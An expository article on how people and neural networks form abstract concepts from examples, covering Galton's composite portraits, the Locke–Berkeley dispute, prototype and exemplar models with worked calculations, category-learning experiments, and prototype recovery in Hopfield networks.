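# How Learning Systems Form Abstract Concepts from Many Examples

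## What it means to form a concept from examples

A person, animal or machine forms a concept when it has met many particular things and comes to treat them as instances of one kind. A child who has seen a few dozen dogs can recognise the next one, guess that it barks, and imagine a blue one. Philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about what is in the child's head when she does this, and psychologists later studied the question with experiments. Researchers now study the same question in artificial neural networks, the programs behind image generators and chatbots. They want to know whether a network that has seen many examples forms separate, reusable ideas such as "red" or "furry", and whether it reasons by combining them.

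### Blended faces and impossible triangles

One old answer is that a general idea is a blend of many examples. The English scientist Francis Galton recounts in *Composite Portraiture* that he proposed laying portraits of several people over one another to make a single face in August 1877, and showed his first results in 1878. Features that all the sitters shared came out clearly, those that a few shared came out faintly, and those peculiar to one person left no trace. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, Galton wrote that he thought many so-called abstract ideas formed in the same way, and he suggested "cumulative idea" as a better name for them.

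The method has an ugly history. Galton worked from mug-shots, and Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite* describes how he used composites to sort people into groups such as criminals and Jewish schoolboys, as if each group had a biological type. Apart from this moral problem, the method has a technical one. Blending portraits can summarise a category but can't find one, because somebody has to decide beforehand whose portraits belong together. Galton knew this, and Pearson quotes him in *Life of Francis Galton* on the "monstrous composites" that come from badly sorted portraits.

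Galton also insisted that his pictures were more than averages. In *Composite Portraiture*, he compared them to a whole statistical table, of which the average is only the bottom line, because the blur at the edges measures how far individuals stray from the type. He reported the objection that what people take for a generalisation is often one vivid case they happened to remember. He replied that his composites had exactly the same problem, for instance when one of the portraits in them had sharp outlines.

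The objection resembles one side of an older dispute about the general idea of a triangle. In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), Locke argued that children know particular things long before they know general truths. He used the general triangle to show how much work it takes to form a general idea. Such a triangle must be neither right-angled nor oblique, neither equilateral nor isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". Locke called it something imperfect that cannot exist, but he also thought people need such ideas to communicate and to enlarge their knowledge.

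The Irish philosopher George Berkeley found this ridiculous. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he invited readers to search their own thoughts for a triangle like that. He proposed using a particular idea instead. When a geometer draws a black line one inch long and shows how to cut it in two, the demonstration covers every line, because the drawn line stands for all the others. A proof about a right-angled isosceles triangle likewise extends to all triangles, provided it never mentions the right angle or the equal sides.

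Harris (1988), in *Locke's Triangles*, argues that readers have widely misinterpreted the passage, and notes that Henry Lee attacked it in 1702, before Berkeley did. Even if Locke didn't deserve the mockery, Berkeley's argument damages the blend theory. Superimposing a thousand triangles on one photographic plate produces a smear, which is blurred but still one particular picture. It can stand for all triangles only if somebody uses it that way, and a sharp triangle would work equally well.

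In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner raises two problems for Berkeley's account. It doesn't explain how a reasoner can be sure of having used only the relevant aspects of the sample triangle, or how the reasoner knows that the samples were varied enough to represent the whole class. David Hume, who sided with Berkeley, attributed the choice of suitable examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Berkeley did concede that a person may consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its angles. This is a large concession, because someone who can attend to three-sidedness and ignore everything else already has something very like a feature.

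### Four things a learner might keep

The quarrel leaves at least four candidates for what remains after many examples.

The learner may keep the arithmetic mean of all the examples it has seen. It then judges a new item by its distance from the mean, even if no example lay near the mean. It judges an unseen combination of properties in the same way.

A learner may instead keep the examples themselves, called exemplars. An exemplar model classifies a new item by its similarity to these exemplars, without using a summary. Psychologists have written exact formulas for this similarity. The model readily accepts a three-legged dog as a dog if it has stored one before. A new combination of features can only be matched partially to several exemplars.

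A prototype is a single typical pattern that represents a category, and the learner may never have observed it. For a prototype learner, a new combination of features is a good member of the category only to the extent that it resembles this pattern, so new items close to the prototype should be the easiest to accept. The prototype and the average can coincide for simple artificial patterns, which has caused much confusion, but in general they differ. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, points out that people judge robins to be very typical birds although robins are hardly average ones.

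The learner may instead keep features, which are internal variables that each represent one property, such as "has fur" or "barks". It describes a new item by setting each variable. Because it can set each one independently of the others, it can also describe combinations of properties it has never seen.

A small example shows how these learners differ. Suppose each observation is a single number, and half are −1 and half are +1. The average is 0, which never appears among the observations.

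| Learner | What it stores | How it treats a 0 | What it produces when asked for an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | as the perfect member | 0 |
| Exemplars | every −1 and +1 it met | as equally far from everything it knows | a remembered −1 or +1 |
| Prototype | +1 (or −1), or one prototype for each cluster if it splits the category | as a poor member | the typical value |
| Features | "size is 1" and a sign with two settings | as an impossible setting | either sign, with size 1 |

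The average learner does badly here because it rates the one impossible value above both of the real ones. Galton's plate would do better. A double exposure of a dot at −1 and a dot at +1 shows two faint dots and nothing in the middle, because the plate averages the brightness at each place, not the positions of the dots. The result of averaging therefore depends on which quantities the learner averages.

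When each observation is a single number, the other three learners produce examples that are hard to tell apart. The differences are clearer with two numbers per observation, say colour (−1 for blue, +1 for red) and shape (−1 for circle, +1 for square). Suppose the learner sees blue circles, blue squares and red circles in equal amounts, but never a red square. The average is (−⅓, −⅓), and the red square at (+1, +1) is further from it than any of the other three combinations. The exemplar learner treats the red square as partly familiar because it has stored red circles, which match in colour, and blue squares, which match in shape. A learner with one prototype per cluster has three prototypes, none of them for the red square. Only the feature learner, which has one two-way switch for colour and one for shape, can already represent the red square by combining the settings for red and square.

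Learning separate features often helps a learner handle combinations missing from its examples, but a combination may be missing because it doesn't occur. Nothing alive has both feathers and fur, yet a learner that treats the two features as independent would accept an animal with both. Handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly, which researchers call compositional generalisation, requires the right parts and some knowledge of which parts go together.

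A second problem is that the exemplar learner must already measure colour and shape separately to judge that a red square is "near" a red circle. Lupyan observes that prototype and exemplar theories have traditionally assumed that the learner has such dimensions available, though it often has to learn them. He traces one idea about how it might do so to William James, who suggested in 1890 that when a property appears with different things, its tie to each of them weakens and the property itself begins to stand out. A learner might therefore pick up "red" from seeing red balls, red cars and red hats, but not from red balls alone.

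### What a neural network stores, and where

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer has its own adjustable number, called a weight, for each input number. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer outputs the answer, such as a score for "dog" and a score for "cat".

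The weights usually start at random, so the network's first answers are usually wrong. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which measures the error, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a network has a single weight, which it multiplies by the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. At that point, the squared error falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase in the weight. A step of 0.05 times that rate moves the weight to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the squared error to 5.76. The next step moves the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer and closer to 3. Large networks learn by the same procedure, with billions of weights and a stream of examples.

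The data, the network's architecture and the error measure, rather than a programmer, determine whether a network trained this way forms an average, a store of examples, a prototype or a set of features. For example, suppose an input is followed equally often by −1 and +1, and the network must predict a single number. Training on squared error pushes its prediction towards 0. A different task or error measure may lead to a different result.

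To see what concepts a network has formed, researchers look at its internal activity. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a network or brain. If a layer has two units and a picture of a red circle drives them to 3 and 1, the representation is the point (3, 1). A layer with a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where distances and directions work as they do in two dimensions.

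Suppose that the same layer responds to a blue circle with (1, 1) and to a blue square with (1, 4). Changing the blue circle to a red circle moves the representation by (2, 0). This is a concept direction, the direction in which a representation moves when one property of the input changes and the rest stay fixed. If the layer responds to a red square with (3, 4), the step from blue to red is again (2, 0), so colour has the same direction for both shapes. If it responds with (1, 6) instead, the step from blue to red among squares is (0, 2), at right angles to the step among circles. The network then has no common direction for "red", even though it responds differently to all four pictures. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

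A shared direction also lets an observer work out the position of a combination the network hasn't seen. The red circle is at (3, 1) and the step from blue circle to blue square is (0, 3), so the red square should be at (3, 4). If the colour and shape directions hold everywhere, the network has a position for the red square before encountering one, though whether its later layers use that position correctly needs a separate test.

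Buckner uses this picture to give a more plausible reading of Locke's general idea of a triangle. The idea may be a region of the space that contains the points for all the different triangles, rather than an image with contradictory angles. In the raw pixels, those points are scattered among the points for squares and rhombuses. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscientists and likens the shapes to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Successive layers of the network flatten the sheets until triangles lie closer to one another than to anything else. The resulting region covers every kind of triangle without having the shape of any particular one. If the network also keeps each triangle's position within the region, it might run the process backwards to produce particular triangles for reasoning, a step that Berkeley and Hume left unexplained.

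### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about whether a learner "has the concept" tend to confuse three questions, and answering one well does very little to answer the others.

A concept can be sharp or blurred in what the learner has stored or in what it produces on request. For example, a learner asked for a triangle might produce a crisp one or a smear. An exemplar store, which keeps the individual examples, is perfectly sharp but contains no generalisation. Sharp output alone therefore does not show that an image generator has abstracted anything.

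A feature can be discrete, taking one of a few values, or graded, varying continuously. Behaviour can be a misleading guide to which kind it is. People treat even strictly defined categories as graded. Lupyan reports that they rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one, and are much more likely to deny that it is a "real" triangle. It is just as easy to mistake something graded for something discrete. Listeners who must answer "b" or "p" seem to hear two separate sounds, but they tend to hear a gradual change when the task doesn't force that choice. Similarly, a system that can answer only "dog" or "cat" will look discrete from outside even if its internal processing is graded.

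Whether a concept is discrete and whether it can be recombined with others are separate questions, because either property can occur without the other. Brightness and size can both be represented on graded scales and still combine freely, while a sharp prototype of a red circle may be useless for imagining a red square. Evidence that a network has switch-like units would therefore not yet show that it can use them in new arrangements.

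### The main positions

On the classical view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. Locke held that the mind makes general ideas out of particular ones, while Berkeley and Hume held that a particular idea becomes general by standing for others of its kind. Galton thought a general impression was a blend of memories. Prototype theorists hold that people compare new things with a typical case, and exemplar theorists hold that people compare them with remembered examples. Theory theorists think people use causal knowledge to decide which properties matter. For example, wings count towards being a bird because they explain flight.

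Buckner argues that deep networks form abstractions by transforming perceptual input layer by layer, using general-purpose learning mechanisms. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), his later book extends this claim to a wide range of human and animal faculties. Rationalists doubt that such mechanisms can learn concepts like those of arithmetic and geometry without built-in help. Some researchers who study networks directly hold that training produces distinct features, which the network then combines. Others hold that it produces a tangle of overlapping, partly memorised patterns that only resembles such a system from outside.

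## Experiments on how people learn categories

If people sort new things by comparing them with a typical case, or prototype, they should sort the prototype itself well even if they have never seen it. The psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele tested this in *On the genesis of abstract ideas* (1968). They used meaningless dot patterns because participants would not already have a prototype for them.

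### The dot patterns

The prototype for each category was a pattern of nine randomly placed dots. Posner and Keele made distortions of it by shifting every dot a random distance, and measured the amount of distortion in bits. At 5 bits, guessing where a dot has moved is as hard as choosing among 32 equally likely places, and at 7.7 bits, among about 208.

Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the third of these experiments and then run it on image-recognition networks. Each person learned three categories from twelve patterns, four heavy (7.7-bit) distortions of each category's prototype, and never saw the prototypes during training. People made an average of 37.5 errors before they reached the required standard. The test then mixed old patterns with the three prototypes, new mild (5-bit)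 distortions and new heavy ones.

People classified the prototypes about as well as the patterns they had practised, but did worse on new mild distortions and worst on new heavy ones. Posner and Keele compared the conditions with sign tests, which count how often one condition beats the other and ignore ties. Twelve of the comparisons between old patterns and prototypes were ties, which left the test with less data, so it is safer to conclude that the test found no reliable difference than that people did equally well on both. There is stronger evidence that people classified prototypes better than other new patterns (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in a hundred tries).

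In their original abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, Posner and Keele also report that people who had memorised more varied patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. They concluded that people extract the prototype "with very high efficiency", but they couldn't tell whether people form it while studying or only when the test pattern appears.

In a 1970 follow-up, Posner and Keele added a delay between training and testing. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, lists the result as a routine finding in this kind of research. Right after training, people often classify the old patterns clearly better than the prototypes. After a long delay, accuracy on the old patterns falls to or below that on the prototypes, which declines less. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people store a prototype separately and that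 it decays more slowly than memories of single patterns. But even after the delay, people classify old patterns better than new distortions, so they seem to remember something about the individual examples.

Repetition affects memory and classification differently. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth in which 108 people sorted cards about fictional members of two clubs. Some combinations of age, education and marital status appeared once, others ten times. People were more likely to recognise a combination they had seen ten times, but they classified it no better than an equally typical one they had seen once. The clubs' prototypes again received the highest ratings. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because half the participants had read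 descriptions of the prototypes beforehand and the published ratings combine both halves.

### The same effect with no prototype stored

The dot experiments seem to favour the prototype theory. To see why they don't settle the matter, it helps to write both theories as formulas. They share a measure of distance, which for two-way features is a weighted count of the features on which two items differ:

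d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + wₘ|xₘ − yₘ|

Each weight w is the share of attention a person gives to that feature, and the weights add up to 1. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate c called sensitivity. In the prototype model, the similarity of an item x to category A depends on a single comparison with A's prototype, p:

S(x, A) = exp[−c · d(x, p)]

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model (1986), the standard exemplar model, has no p. It compares x with every stored example y of category A and adds up the results:

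S(x, A) = Σ exp[−c · d(x, y)]

Both models then turn similarity into a choice in the same way:

P(A given x) = S(x, A) / [S(x, A) + S(x, B)]

Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, fitted prototype and exemplar models to people who were learning to tell apart two cartoon species, Febbles and Badoons. The animals varied in eight features, each with two versions, such as a long or short neck and spots or stripes. Each animal can be written as eight digits, one per feature, with 11111111 as the prototype Febble and 00000000 as the prototype Badoon. People studied four Febbles (11111100, 01110111, 10101111 and 11011011) and four Badoons, which were the same strings with every digit flipped. They did not study either prototype.

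Suppose a learner stores only these eight animals, attends equally to all the features, and halves the similarity for every mismatch. The prototype Febble differs from each stored Febble in two features, so its similarity to each is ¼ and the total is 1. It differs from each stored Badoon in six features, so its similarity to each is 1/64 and the total is 1/16. The learner answers "Febble" with probability 1 / (1 + 1/16), or 0.94.

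The animal 11111100 is a Febble the learner has stored. It matches itself perfectly, which contributes 1, and differs from each of the other three Febbles in four features, which brings the Febble total to 1.19. One Badoon is its exact opposite and contributes almost nothing, but the other three also differ from it in four features each, so the Badoon total is 0.19. The probability of "Febble" is therefore 0.86, which is lower than for the animal the learner has never seen.

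| Test animal | Features changed from the prototype | P("Febble"), exemplar model | P("Febble"), prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111111, never studied | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 01111111, new | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 11111100, studied | 2 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 00111111, new | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 00110111, new | 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 00011111, new | 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The pattern in the last two columns matters, but the levels don't mean much, since a researcher would fit a separate sensitivity for each model. In both models, the value is highest for the prototype and falls steadily with distance from it. With this training set, the exemplar model gives the unseen prototype a higher value than the studied animals at any sensitivity, because the studied animals lie closer to the other species. The patterns differ only among animals at the same distance from the prototype. There, the exemplar model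 gives studied animals higher values than new ones, and new animals near a studied one higher values than new animals far from all of them.

Hintzman's model, MINERVA 2, can describe a typical Febble, whereas a sum of similarities can only sort animals. The model stores every experience as a separate trace, a list of features marked +1, −1 or 0 for unknown. A cue activates all the traces at once, each with a strength equal to the cube of its similarity to the cue. A similarity of 0.8 gives a strength of 0.512, while a similarity of 0.2 gives only 0.008. The model then adds up the traces feature by feature, weighted by these strengths.

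Suppose we write the four stored Febbles with −1 in place of 0, and the word "Febble" activates all four equally and no Badoons. Each of the eight features is +1 in three of the animals and −1 in the fourth, so each feature sums to +2 across the four. The result is the prototype, although no trace of it was stored. People who describe a clear typical case might therefore be computing it on the spot.

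Hintzman also reproduced the effect of the delay by erasing features from the traces at random. An old pattern's advantage comes largely from one trace, so it shrinks when that trace decays. The prototype is affected less because it draws on all the traces, which rarely lose the same features. The slow fading of prototypes, once a main argument for a separate prototype memory, can therefore be explained without one.

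### Neighbours, exceptions and practice

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer looked for items about which the theories make different predictions. Their 1978 paper introduced the context model, which Nosofsky later generalised. MacLellan and colleagues report that its second experiment used geometric shapes with four features, each with two possible values. Five shapes were in category A and four in category B. The key items are 1110 and 1010, both in category A, whose prototype is 1111. 1110 is at least as close to the prototype as 1010 however a person weights the features, so someone who learns by comparing items with the prototype should find 1110 at least as easy.

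But two other members of A differ from 1010 in only one feature, and no member of B does. For 1110, one member of A and two of B differ in only one feature. If every mismatch halves the similarity, the exemplar formula gives a 0.72 chance of a correct answer for 1010 and 0.65 for 1110. As predicted, people were more accurate on 1010, which is hard to explain with a single prototype per category. However, studying a category of only five items over and over encourages memorisation.

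J. David Smith and John Paul Minda's *Prototypes in the mist* (1998) tested whether people start with prototypes and rely on memorised examples later. In the condition that MacLellan and colleagues describe, 16 people learned to sort 14 six-letter nonsense words into two categories over 560 trials. Each category had a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception. The exception shared only one letter with its own prototype and five with the rival one, so a learner who used only prototypes could not classify it correctly.

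People sorted the prototypes and the ordinary words correctly from early on, but at first they consistently put the exceptions in the wrong category. Accuracy on the exceptions didn't change for the first three tenths of training. It began to rise around the fourth tenth, and about halfway through training people were getting the exceptions right on average. Smith and Minda interpret this as a shift from using prototypes to using exemplars.

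The shift may be real, but a learner that stores only exemplars can also produce it if its sensitivity rises with practice. When each mismatch halves similarity, the exemplar formula gives the exception a 0.42 chance of a correct answer, because its total similarity to its many near neighbours in the wrong category outweighs its match to its own stored trace. When each mismatch cuts similarity to a quarter, the chance rises to 0.64. The prototype's chance rises from 0.84 to 0.90. People who only became better at telling similar words apart would therefore appear to have changed strategy.

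MacLellan and colleagues propose an account in which people don't have to switch between prototypes and exemplars. Their program, a version of an older system called Cobweb, sorts examples into a tree. Single examples sit at the tips, and each branching point above them summarises the examples below it, so the tree contains both exemplars and prototypes. For each new example, the program chooses the arrangement that maximises mutual information, a measure of how much knowing an item's place in the tree helps to predict its features. To answer a question, it combines predictions from many points in the tree, giving more weight to the points that fit the item best.

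This program gets the exceptions wrong at first, stays wrong for a while and then improves, much as people do. It also ranks the items of Medin and Schaffer's second experiment almost exactly as the context model does. The match to the practice effect deserves less credit because it depends on a setting that controls how much evidence the program needs before it relies on a small group. When that setting is below 0.6, the program sorts even the exceptions correctly from the first tenth of training. At 2, the value MacLellan and colleagues chose to show the effect, it has the human-like delay. They acknowledge this and claim only a qualitative match.

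### Caricatures

When people learn categories against each other, the best member of a category may be one that exaggerates the difference between them, as a caricature does, rather than the central member, as in the cases above. Suppose one species of bird has beaks of 4, 5 and 6 cm and another has beaks of 7, 8 and 9 cm. The average beak of the short-beaked species is 5 cm, but a 4 cm beak is a safer sign of that species because it is further from the other species' range. Psychologists call this shift in the best member "idealisation by contrast".

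Robert Goldstone (1996) showed that people classified caricatures better than prototypes when the learning conditions encouraged them to relate two concepts to each other. They classified prototypes better when the conditions encouraged them to treat each concept on its own, for instance by forming an image of it or by seeing long runs of one category before the other. Tyler Davis and Bradley Love (2010) reported that people remember the typical member of a category as further from the competing category than the true average is.

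A model that stores exemplars already favours caricatures when it has to choose between categories, even if its memories are undistorted. If every centimetre of difference halves similarity, the formula gives the 5 cm beak a 0.82 chance of being classified correctly and the 4 cm beak a 0.89 chance. A shifted memory of the typical member is harder to explain by accurate storage and simple averaging. It suggests that the need to tell categories apart affects what people store, or at least what they reconstruct, so the prototype can differ from the average even for simple artificial categories.

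### Looking for both in the brain

Brain scans can help resolve some of these ambiguities, because two models can predict the same answers but different levels of familiarity for each item. In the worked case above, both models classify the prototype as a Febble with high confidence. In the exemplar model, the prototype's total similarity to everything in memory, Febbles and Badoons together, is 1.06, lower than the 1.38 for a studied animal. In the prototype model, the prototype scores 1.00 and the studied animal only 0.27. Activity in a brain region should follow the exemplar model's numbers if the region compares items with stored examples, and the prototype model's numbers if it compares them with a prototype.

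In earlier scanning studies, Mack and colleagues (2013) found only exemplar signals and Bowman and Zeithamova (2018) found only prototype signals, but the tasks were different. Bowman and colleagues therefore designed the Febble task to encourage both. The animals people studied were fairly similar to their prototypes, which favours abstraction, and people looked at labelled animals without having to respond, which favours memory for individual animals. Forty people took part, and the analysis covers 29 of them. They went through four rounds of study and testing in the scanner and then took a longer final test.

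During learning, the prototype model's values correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, and in the front part of the hippocampus, a structure central to memory. The exemplar model's values correlated with activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex. The evidence is clearer for the exemplar model, which fit activity in both of its regions reliably better than the prototype model did. In the prototype regions, the difference between the two models during learning was too small to be reliable. Because the analysis averaged over the group, it does not show whether each person had both kinds of signal.

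People's answers also point to a mixture. In tests during learning, they were right about 83% of the studied animals and 77% of new animals that were equally far from the prototype. Hintzman had warned that such a gap needn't count against prototypes, because the average of the patterns a learner has seen usually lies closer to them than to other distortions of the experimenter's prototype. The Febble set rules out this explanation, at least for a learner who attends equally to all the features. Each feature is altered in exactly one of the four studied Febbles, so their average is equally far from every animal with two altered features, studied or not. The six-point gap therefore requires some memory of particular animals.

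By the final test, the exemplar signals were no longer detectable, the advantage for studied animals was no longer reliable, and the prototype model fitted 66% of the people best. Smith and Minda described the opposite order. Differences between the categories probably explain much of this. Smith and Minda's exceptions forced people to remember individual words, whereas people could classify every Febble correctly by its prototype and had little reason to remember individual animals. Bowman and colleagues found no clear switch between the two kinds of signal during learning.

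In a companion study, also from 2020, Bowman and Zeithamova found that the closeness of the examples to the prototype mattered more for learning than their number. This only partly conflicts with Posner and Keele, whose learners benefited from varied examples when the new patterns were highly distorted. It also qualifies a routine finding listed by Hintzman, that people generalise better from larger categories. Examples close to the prototype make it easy to see what they have in common, and varied ones show how much members can differ from it. More examples may help little if they do neither.

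### The dot patterns, given to image networks

Van Maldegem and colleagues ran the 1968 experiment on three convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters: AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, dating from between 2012 and 2017. All three had already learned to classify photographs, which stood in for a person's lifetime of seeing. The researchers replaced the last layer of each network and trained it on four heavy distortions from each of three categories, until the network classified all twelve correctly in two consecutive passes. AlexNet made 34.72 errors before reaching that point, close to the human figure of 37.5, while DenseNet made 9.59 and ResNet 6.52.

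All three networks were reliably better on the patterns they had trained on than on the prototypes, whereas people had shown no reliable difference. Still, AlexNet and DenseNet classified the unseen prototypes better than the other new patterns. ResNet did about equally well on prototypes and new mild distortions. Van Maldegem and colleagues call the findings preliminary and suggest that a combination of prototype and exemplar theories may describe the networks best.

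The statistical evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest because the 20 scores for each network are not independent. They come from the 20 ways of choosing three categories out of six, so each category appears in half of them, and one odd dot pattern can skew ten scores. The study left out the second-day test because that test had made little difference in 1968, so the results don't bear on forgetting. The networks' scores are also a poor guide to what the networks store, since a pure store of examples may or may not produce a prototype effect, depending on the training set.

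### Where behaviour runs out

The experiments on people have the same difficulty. Bowman and colleagues point out that the two models' fits tend to be correlated. Someone who remembered only individual animals would still give answers that the prototype model fits quite well, because an animal that resembles the stored Febbles usually resembles the prototype Febble too. Careful designs, such as Medin and Schaffer's, can distinguish the models to a limited extent. But such results rule out only a particular formula, and its defenders can often revise it to fit by adding a second prototype or letting sensitivity change with practice.

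Posner and Keele's doubt about when people form a prototype also remains, because people who form one during study can give the same answers as people who compute it from stored examples during the test. Critics can make the same objection to language models, whose apparent grasp of a concept may rest on many similar cases in the training text.

None of these tasks tested whether people can recombine what they have learned. The experimenters also supplied the features, such as necks, spots and letters, although Lupyan notes that a learner often has to discover them first. Researchers can more easily study what a learner has stored, and whether it comes in reusable parts, in an artificial network, because they can inspect and measure its memory directly, which they cannot do with a human volunteer.

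## How networks recover a sharp prototype from noisy examples

Suppose a prototype is a picture made of black and white pixels, and every example is a noisy copy in which each pixel has a 0.75 chance of matching the prototype. If black is 1 and white is 0, the average of many examples approaches 0.75, a dark grey, where the prototype is black, and 0.25, a light grey, where it is white. Averaging more examples brings the pixels closer to these two greys but doesn't make the picture sharper.

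A majority vote instead gives each pixel the colour that most of the examples have there. With three examples, the vote is right if all three match the prototype (a chance of 0.75³, or 0.42) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 0.42), so it is right 84% of the time. With five examples it is right 90% of the time, and with eleven about 97%. The vote uses no information beyond the average. It applies a threshold that rounds the average to 0 or 1, which produces a sharp image from repeated examples.

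The vote works only if each pixel matches the prototype more often than not. The errors must also be independent, because an error that most examples share becomes part of the result. The method also has Galton's problem that somebody must decide which pictures belong in the same vote, although some networks can do this sorting themselves.

### A memory that settles

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of N units, each set to +1 or −1, with a weight connecting every pair. To store K patterns, the network sets the weight between units i and j to

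Wᵢⱼ = (1/K) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern and the sum runs over all K patterns. The weight is positive if the two units usually agree and negative if they usually differ. This is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because each weight depends only on the activity of the two units it connects.

To recall something, the network starts in some state s and updates one unit at a time. Unit i adds up Wᵢⱼsⱼ over all the other units and becomes +1 if the total is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Hopfield also defined a quantity called the energy:

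E = −½ Σ Wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

An update never raises the energy, so the network eventually reaches a state in which no unit changes. That state is an attractor if many nearby starting states lead to it.

For example, let the prototype be six units that are all +1, and store six examples, each with a different unit flipped to −1. Any two units agree in four of the examples and differ in two, so every weight is (4 − 2)/6, or ⅓. Now start from the example whose first unit is −1. That unit receives 5 × ⅓, which is positive, so it flips to +1. Every other unit receives 4 × ⅓ − ⅓ = 1 and stays as it is. The energy falls from −1.67 to −5, and the network has settled on the prototype, which nobody stored. None of the six stored examples is stable. (The mirror image, with all units at −1, is a second attractor, because reversing every unit leaves the products in the storage rule unchanged.)

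The total that reaches each unit is a weighted majority vote among the stored patterns. Each pattern contributes its own value for that unit, multiplied by its overlap with the current state, meaning the number of other units on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. Patterns that resemble the current state therefore count most. This weighting replaces the sorting that Galton had to do by hand. In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026) made distorted copies of ten prototypes, shuffled them together and stored them in a network. With ten or more copies of each prototype, the network recovered the prototype almost perfectly from a new distorted copy. To compute a pixel average for comparison, the researchers had to know which copy came from which prototype, information the network never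 had.

### How many examples, and how noisy

McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, worked out when such a prototype is stable. Suppose M of the K stored patterns are examples of one prototype, and each unit of an example is wrong with probability p. On average, an example then contributes (1 − 2p)² times as much to each weight as a clean copy of the prototype would. With p = 0.25, four noisy examples are worth one clean copy. The prototype is stable if, at every unit,

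M(1 − 2p)² > the opposing interference from the other K − M patterns

If the other patterns are random, the interference is roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance K/N. The probability of an error at any one unit is then

P(error) = ½ [1 − erf(M(1 − 2p)² √(N/2K))]

where erf is the error function, which rises towards 1 as its argument grows. For a single clean pattern (M = 1, p = 0), this is the standard formula for an ordinary Hopfield memory. That memory can hold about 0.138N random patterns, at which point 0.36% of units are wrong. Beyond this, the errors tend to cascade.

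A network of 250 units can hold about 34 random patterns by this standard. If it stores 1,000 unrelated patterns alongside the examples, then according to the formula it needs about 12 examples to recover the prototype at p = 0.15, 22 at p = 0.25 and 62 at p = 0.35. The network can therefore recover a prototype even when it stores too many patterns to recall any individual one.

McAlister and colleagues tested a network of this size. With 1,000 unrelated patterns and few examples, the network settled far from the prototype even at p = 0.15, but with enough examples it settled on or very near the prototype at every noise level they tried. Networks can also store several prototypes at once, up to the same limit of about 0.138 per unit. When the researchers used half as many prototypes as units, no prototype formed, however many examples they added. They report that the experiments fell short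 of the theory in some respects, which they attribute to small networks and limited numbers of examples.

The theory replaces each weight by its expected value, which is safe only with many examples. The four Febbles of the previous section, each with a different pair of altered features, show what can go wrong with few. Two features from the same pair agree in every studied animal, so their weight is 1, while features from different pairs agree in exactly half, so their weight is 0. In a Hopfield network that stored these animals, the prototype would be stable, but no more so than the four studied Febbles and eleven other patterns.

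The storage rule matters too. Lansner and colleagues compared seven rules that use only information available at each connection, on networks with sparse patterns of 0s and 1s. In the setting they describe in most detail, with 10% noise, about five examples of each prototype were enough for the network to recall 90% of prototypes without error. One rule, which Willshaw and colleagues proposed in 1969, failed completely. Its connections are either on or off, and a single coincidence between two active units switches a connection on permanently. Because these connections can't count coincidences, as a vote across examples requires, a coincidence in one noisy example has as much effect as one repeated in twenty examples.

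Two rules derived from probability theory could hold roughly four times as many prototypes as the plain Hebbian rule. But when the network held only a few prototypes, these rules did worse than most of the others, because they tended to form attractors at individual examples or at false patterns close to the prototype. A rule with a larger capacity can store more memories without merging them.

### Prototypes at several levels

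Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced a more powerful version of the network in 2016, the dense associative memory. Its energy depends on the overlap between the current state s and each stored pattern ξ, raised to a power n:

E = −Σ (ξ · s)ⁿ

With n = 2 this is essentially the original Hopfield network. When the network updates a unit, it weights each stored pattern by roughly the pattern's overlap with the current state, raised to the power n − 1. A pattern with twice the overlap of another gets twice the weight when n = 2 and 512 times the weight when n = 10. Many patterns contribute to the result when n is low, but as n increases, the nearest one comes to determine it and the network acts as an exemplar memory. Hintzman's MINERVA 2 cubes similarities, which corresponds to n = 4.

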